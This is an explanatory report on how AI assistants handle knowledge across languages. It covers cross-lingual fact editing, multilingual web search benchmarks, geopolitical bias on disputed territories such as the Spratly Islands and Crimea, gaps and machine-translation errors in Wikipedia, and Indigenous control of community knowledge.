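Editing the weights usually changed the answer only in English. ReMaKE did better in every language, especially when the prompt included examples in both languages, but a correction in English still changed the answer in Thai only a third of the time. The search was accurate more than 90% of the time, so most of these failures must have happened after it. Some may be scoring errors, because an answer had to match a machine-translated one exactly.

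ReMaKE had little effect on unrelated answers, scoring at least 93.9% in all twelve languages on a test of whether they stayed the same. An earlier method that added a correction to every prompt scored 38.5% in English and below 6% in the other languages.

A correction can also affect other answers. If a correction gave Löhlein's birthplace as Munich, the model should also answer that he was born in Bavaria. *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (2024) tests questions that require several linked facts and finds that existing methods have particular trouble when the correction and the question are in different languages. It proposes training the retriever to tell a correction from others that closely resemble it.

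### How well do current assistants search?

The assistants people use in late 2026 can search the web and usually decide when to do so. Developers can train a model to make this decision, as Qi and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. Models of any size still depend heavily on search for recent facts.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on each day's news for two weeks in February 2026. Its 2,100 five-option questions were based on articles from six BBC services, each with its own journalists, and written in the language of the articles. Accuracy was 89–97% with web search and 51–61% without it. Guessing would give about 20%, so the chatbots could often infer a plausible answer without search, but they couldn't have learned the events in training.

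All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English pages that gave different details, on questions such as when and where a Lamborghini crashed in Kanpur. On Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Across all the languages, more than 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or failing to find a relevant one.

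The Hindi questions came from different articles, so they may also have been harder. The multiple-choice format made all the chatbots look better than they would in ordinary use. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17 points on average.

An assistant may also look for fewer sources in some languages. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compares the pages that AI products cited when answering questions about mental health. On the three questions asked in all seven languages, ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. It cited none in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese answers.

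A lack of web pages can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese has plenty. Perplexity, an AI search service, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language. ChatGPT may not have searched the web in some cases. The number of sources doesn't show whether an answer was right, but a user who gets no sources can't check the answer.

To answer harder questions, an assistant must search several times and combine what it finds. In early 2025, most models scored below 10% on *BrowseComp-ZH*, a set of 289 difficult questions to be answered by searching the Chinese web. The best system, OpenAI's DeepResearch, scored 42.9%.

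Newer models can do much more, but they still have trouble choosing which languages to search. In *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in late 2026 on 200 tasks that require clues from at least two languages. They gave each task in English, Chinese and a third language connected with one of the clues. One task leads to the Bosnian town of Čelinac through a church whose name is recorded only in French and a person whose name is recorded only in Serbian.

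Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average accuracy, at 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the lowest, at 33.8%. Neither English nor Chinese was the best language to ask in for every model.

The models stayed in English or the language of the question in only 5.8% of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify. In 22.2%, they switched to a language that didn't have the missing clue, and in 37.8%, they searched some of the necessary languages but not all. In most of the other errors, the models searched in the right languages but failed to find or connect the clues.

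These categories don't prove what caused each failure. A model that missed a language might have failed anyway, since the tasks are also difficult puzzles. CocoonBench has no version with all the clues in English for comparison.

*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) describes a test designed for such a comparison. The test keeps the questions and answers of an existing English benchmark in English but divides the supporting documents equally among 12 languages. A lower score than on the English original would point to trouble finding or using evidence in other languages. The test doesn't measure any further loss that might occur when people ask their questions in those languages.

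## What bias can retrieved documents bring in?

A retriever can return only what its corpus contains, so answers based on retrieved text take on the corpus's outlook, gaps and errors. In tests on disputed territories, searching Wikipedia in several languages made larger models' answers depend less on the language of the question, but it made two small models more biased. Searching more languages doesn't help when the articles are bad translations of one another, or when nobody has written the knowledge down.

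A corpus can slant answers by having more text about some places than others, even if all of it is true. For example, the collections that Google researchers searched for cultural facts leaned towards the United States. Text can also repeat prejudices, which may be why web search made Gemini's answers more stereotyped.

### Questions about disputed territories

In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested how the language of the documents changes a model's answers. Their benchmark, BordIRLines, pairs 720 questions about 251 disputed territories with Wikipedia passages in 49 languages. Each question asks which country a territory belongs to, and is written in English or in the language of a country that claims it. The territories come from an earlier dataset, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), whose source was an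 English Wikipedia article.

The retriever found ten passages for each question. Li and colleagues varied which Wikipedias it could search:

- the one in the question's language;
- the English one;
- both of these;
- all relevant languages, meaning English and those of all the claimants;
- only a language other than the question's, such as Arabic for a question in Spanish about Ceuta, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast.

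They measured consistency as the share of language pairs in which the model named the same country. For a territory with questions in n languages,

consistency = matching pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

A second measure, geopolitical bias, applies to territories with a known controller, which are 161 of the 251. Let C be how often the model names the controlling country when asked in that country's language, and N how often it does so when asked in the other claimants' languages. Then

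bias = (C − N) / N

Without retrieval, GPT-4o had C = 77.4% and N = 67.7%, for a bias of 14.3%. For example, it was more likely to say that a territory belonged to Spain if the question was in Spanish.

### The Spratly Islands

Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei, the Philippines, China and Taiwan all claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The table shows which country GPT-4o named and the consistency calculated with the formula.

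| Passages | English, Malay, Tagalog, Vietnamese | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vietnam | China | China | 47% |
| Question's language | Vietnam | China | China | 47% |
| All relevant languages | Vietnam | Vietnam | China | 67% |
| English only | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam | 100% |

Without passages, the four answers naming Vietnam make six matching pairs and the two naming China make one, so 7 of the 15 pairs (47%) match.

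GPT-4o scored 100% with English passages, but a model can do that by taking the same side in every language, so it isn't clear that the answers were better. The prompt also told GPT-4o to choose one claimant and not to answer "all" or "none", so it couldn't say that the islands are in dispute.

The passages were only one source of bias. In another version of the test, the model had to cite its passages and explain its choice. Even when all the passages were in English, it chose Vietnam in Vietnamese, the Philippines in Tagalog and China in the other four languages. The retriever returned one passage for every language, and that passage lists the claims alphabetically without favouring any. In its explanations, the model called Vietnam's claims "well-established" in the Vietnamese case, but stressed in the simplified Chinese case that China administers the islands as part of Hainan province.

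Having to cite sources, a common remedy for bias, didn't make the model's answers balanced. A reader who opened that passage would see all six claims, but many readers won't check.

Retrieved passages can reverse a model's answer, as they did on the question of Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's answers in English, Russian and Ukrainian all assigned Crimea to Russia. With retrieval, they all assigned it to Ukraine, whichever languages the passages were in. The passages largely favoured Ukraine, as do most governments, so many people would call this an improvement, but a corpus that favoured Russia might have had the opposite effect. Answers were 100% consistent across the three languages both times, so the consistency score alone would not have revealed the change.

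### Results across all the disputes

With retrieval, the English answers of all four main models matched the listed controller more often. Its effect on consistency depended on the languages searched. Averaged over ten runs, passages in the question's language raised the consistency of Command R, a model trained for retrieval, from 64.2% to 74.3%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 79.9% to 77.2%. Searching all relevant languages raised Command R's consistency to 78.7%.

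Li and colleagues conclude that retrieval reliably reduces geopolitical bias, but their full results for seven models support this only for the larger ones. These results differ slightly from the ten-run averages.

| Model | No passages | Question's language | All relevant languages | Another language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3% | 3.0% | 3.6% | −4.5% |
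| Command R | 31.2% | 12.9% | 6.1% | −0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4% | 24.5% | 13.0% | −9.0% |
| Llama 3 3B | −5.8% | 12.6% | 1.9% | −8.3% |
| Llama 3 1B | 6.3% | 11.3% | 18.4% | −6.1% |
| Command R 7B | 3.5% | 45.8% | 40.9% | 16.7% |

The last column is the best evidence that documents reflect a national viewpoint. Replacing passages in the question's language with passages in another language lowered the bias figure for all seven models and made it negative for five. These five models became more likely to name the controlling country when the question was in a rival's language.

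The measure is noisy, however. When GPT-4o received passages in the question's language, its bias was lower with either the relevant or the irrelevant passages alone than with both together. This is hard to explain if the content of the passages determines the bias.

Searching all relevant languages is a promising remedy, but English passages alone made five of the seven models even more consistent, as expected when every question draws on the same encyclopedia. Consistency is a poor target on its own. Llama 3 1B was most consistent with no passages, at 93.5%, although its English answers were no better than random choice.

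Even with the multilingual search, 94% of the passages retrieved for English questions were in English. For Armenian and Lao questions, all the passages were in the language of the question, while for Nepali questions, most were in other languages. To show English speakers several viewpoints, a system would probably have to reserve space in the prompt for passages in each claimant's language.

A balanced set of passages is also hard to define. The annotation instructions classify "Ceuta is a Moroccan city under Spanish sovereignty" as supporting Spain, which some readers would dispute. GPT-4o, which labelled most of the passages, agreed fairly well with people on whether a passage was relevant but poorly on which side it supported.

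Another proposed remedy is to have the model argue through conflicting documents before it answers. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tests this on the same kind of dispute, but measures how often the answer matches the country that controls the territory. A high score would not show that the model had described the dispute fairly, only that it usually named the controlling country.

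### How uneven are the collections?

Searching in several languages helps only if each Wikipedia has relevant articles. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, took the most-viewed 5% of articles in each of the ten largest editions in 2024 and checked which also existed in the others. English Wikipedia had roughly 60–70% of the popular Spanish and Portuguese articles, so a system that searched only English would find no matching article for about a third of them. Most other editions had only 5–13% of the popular English articles, partly because 5% of English Wikipedia is more than 300,000 articles.

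Wikidata, the knowledge graph that translation systems search for names, also has uneven coverage. According to *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026), Western nationalities had 5.5 times the share of entries that their populations would predict, while those of the Global South had 0.27 times, a per-head difference of about 20 to 1. Fewer than 10% of entries had a description in Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. Retrievers rely partly on these descriptions, so even when the right entry exists, it is harder to find.

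The study recommends editing campaigns for Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and cites earlier campaigns, such as those for biographies of women, as evidence that they can narrow gaps. This evidence does not show whether the new entries would improve a model's answers.

Article counts can make a small Wikipedia look richer than it is. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every edition except the English one through filters designed for messy web text. The filters removed 29% of all articles, mostly near-copies that differed only in a name or a number. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles, many of them written by bots. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles because they were exact copies, often containing just the word for "reference".

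Copies like these can crowd out useful passages. In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 pages about different places consist of the same sentence. A retriever that keeps five passages could return that sentence five times.

Some small editions are good, though. The audit put 113 of the languages with the fewest resources in its top quality tier, which suggests that committed editors matter more than size.

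Filtering is the remedy with the most direct evidence. Language models trained on the filtered text mostly matched or outperformed those trained on the original, with the largest gains for the worst editions. Tatariya and colleagues didn't test retrieval, but removing copies should help there for the reason above. Their filters can't detect a false sentence that appears only once.

### Errors from machine translation

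Many such sentences come from machine translation. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr began managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he deleted almost everything in it. One Greenlandic article gave Canada's population as 41. Volunteers who read the languages and work on four African-language editions told the magazine that, by their estimate, 40–60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

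The article is mainly about training. Models learn a language partly from its Wikipedia, so bad articles lead to worse translations, which people then use to write more bad articles. Retrieval can pass on errors more directly. Once a system has indexed the Greenlandic page, it can put the figure of 41 into a prompt without any retraining, and the citation makes the answer look reliable.

Zhu and Walker viewed machine translation more favourably. They found that after Wikipedia added Google Translate to its translation tool in January 2019, the number of translated articles rose by 139%, with no loss of quality. However, they judged quality by the articles' structure and by how many of them editors deleted. A well-structured article can be wrong, and an edition with few editors may delete very little. The largest editions also gained more than ten times as much as the smallest.

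Translation also weakens the case for searching many languages. The share of translated articles that came from English rose from 68% to 81%. Passages in five languages may therefore all come from one English article, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that the article is right.

Newer AI models also introduce errors, even in large Wikipedia editions. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes a non-profit that paid people to translate articles with chatbots. One draft cited a page of a book for the origins of a French noble family, but the page doesn't mention the family. A chatbot that cited the article would pass on the false reference, and a user would have to find the book to discover the error.

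In response, Wikipedia's editors agreed to block any of these translators who makes a fifth unverifiable addition after four warnings in six months. The non-profit now uses a second model to compare each draft with the original. It says early results are good but gives no error rates. The smallest Wikipedia editions have the fewest people to enforce such blocking rules.

### Knowledge that nobody has published

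Some knowledge is missing from Wikipedia because its editors need published sources. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on writing Wikipedia articles automatically, notes that editors in African languages struggle partly because they lack sources in those languages. An elder may know the history of a village, but an editor can't cite a conversation. Without a published account, there is no article for a text retriever to find.

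Craft knowledge is even harder to put into a corpus. A potter may judge by touch when clay is ready to fire, and a written description would leave out much of what an apprentice learns. Video could record more of it, but the systems in these studies search text and, at most, still images.

This kind of gap is easy to overlook because the model may still answer, using a traveller's account or a description of a neighbouring people's pottery instead. To fill the gap, someone has to record the knowledge, and the people who hold it may not want it recorded.

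### Who controls knowledge once a machine can search it?

Recording oral knowledge makes it available to outsiders as well as to the community's children. In *EMRIP19* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus told a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that others were already scraping and compiling Indigenous languages, oral histories and knowledge without consent. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of a panel on the subject raised the same concern but also saw a chance to revive languages and preserve oral histories.

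Retrieval gives a community more control over its stories than training does, at least in principle. Developers can't easily remove a story from a model's weights, but the owner of a corpus can delete a document so that later searches of that corpus won't return it. The owner could also restrict who can search the corpus, or require answers to name the storyteller.

This control has limits. Each retrieved passage goes to the company that runs the model, and only a contract or the law stops that company from keeping it. If anyone posts a copy on the open web, search engines can find it regardless of the community's rules.

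In *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, Miole and Park (2026) argue that Indigenous peoples should have real authority over how AI systems use their data and knowledge. One way to provide this authority is a data commons, a shared collection with rules about who may use it and for what. The GovLab, a research centre in New York, presents such commons as a possible middle path to self-determination over data. With Microsoft and UNESCO, it has announced a New Commons Incubator to support Indigenous-led collections of language and culture.

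The best evidence that a community can build such a collection comes from speech recognition. Te Hiku, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, combined archive recordings with new ones from fluent speakers. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Te Hiku's 2021 model transcribed Māori with 92% accuracy, higher than the large technology companies achieved. Te Hiku's co-director, Peter-Lucas Jones, compares data to land and warns that people who lose control of their data will be "landless in the digital world, too".

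Te Hiku's model transcribes speech rather than retrieving documents, but transcription would make recorded oral history searchable. If the 92% accuracy refers to words, about one word in twelve is wrong, and errors in names would harm searches most. The result doesn't show that a community's own corpus improves a model's answers. To test that, researchers could ask a model the same questions twice, once with the community's documents and once with ordinary web results, and have community members judge the answers.

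A community that keeps its corpus closed also faces a drawback, because outsiders' assistants will keep answering questions about the community from what other people have written.
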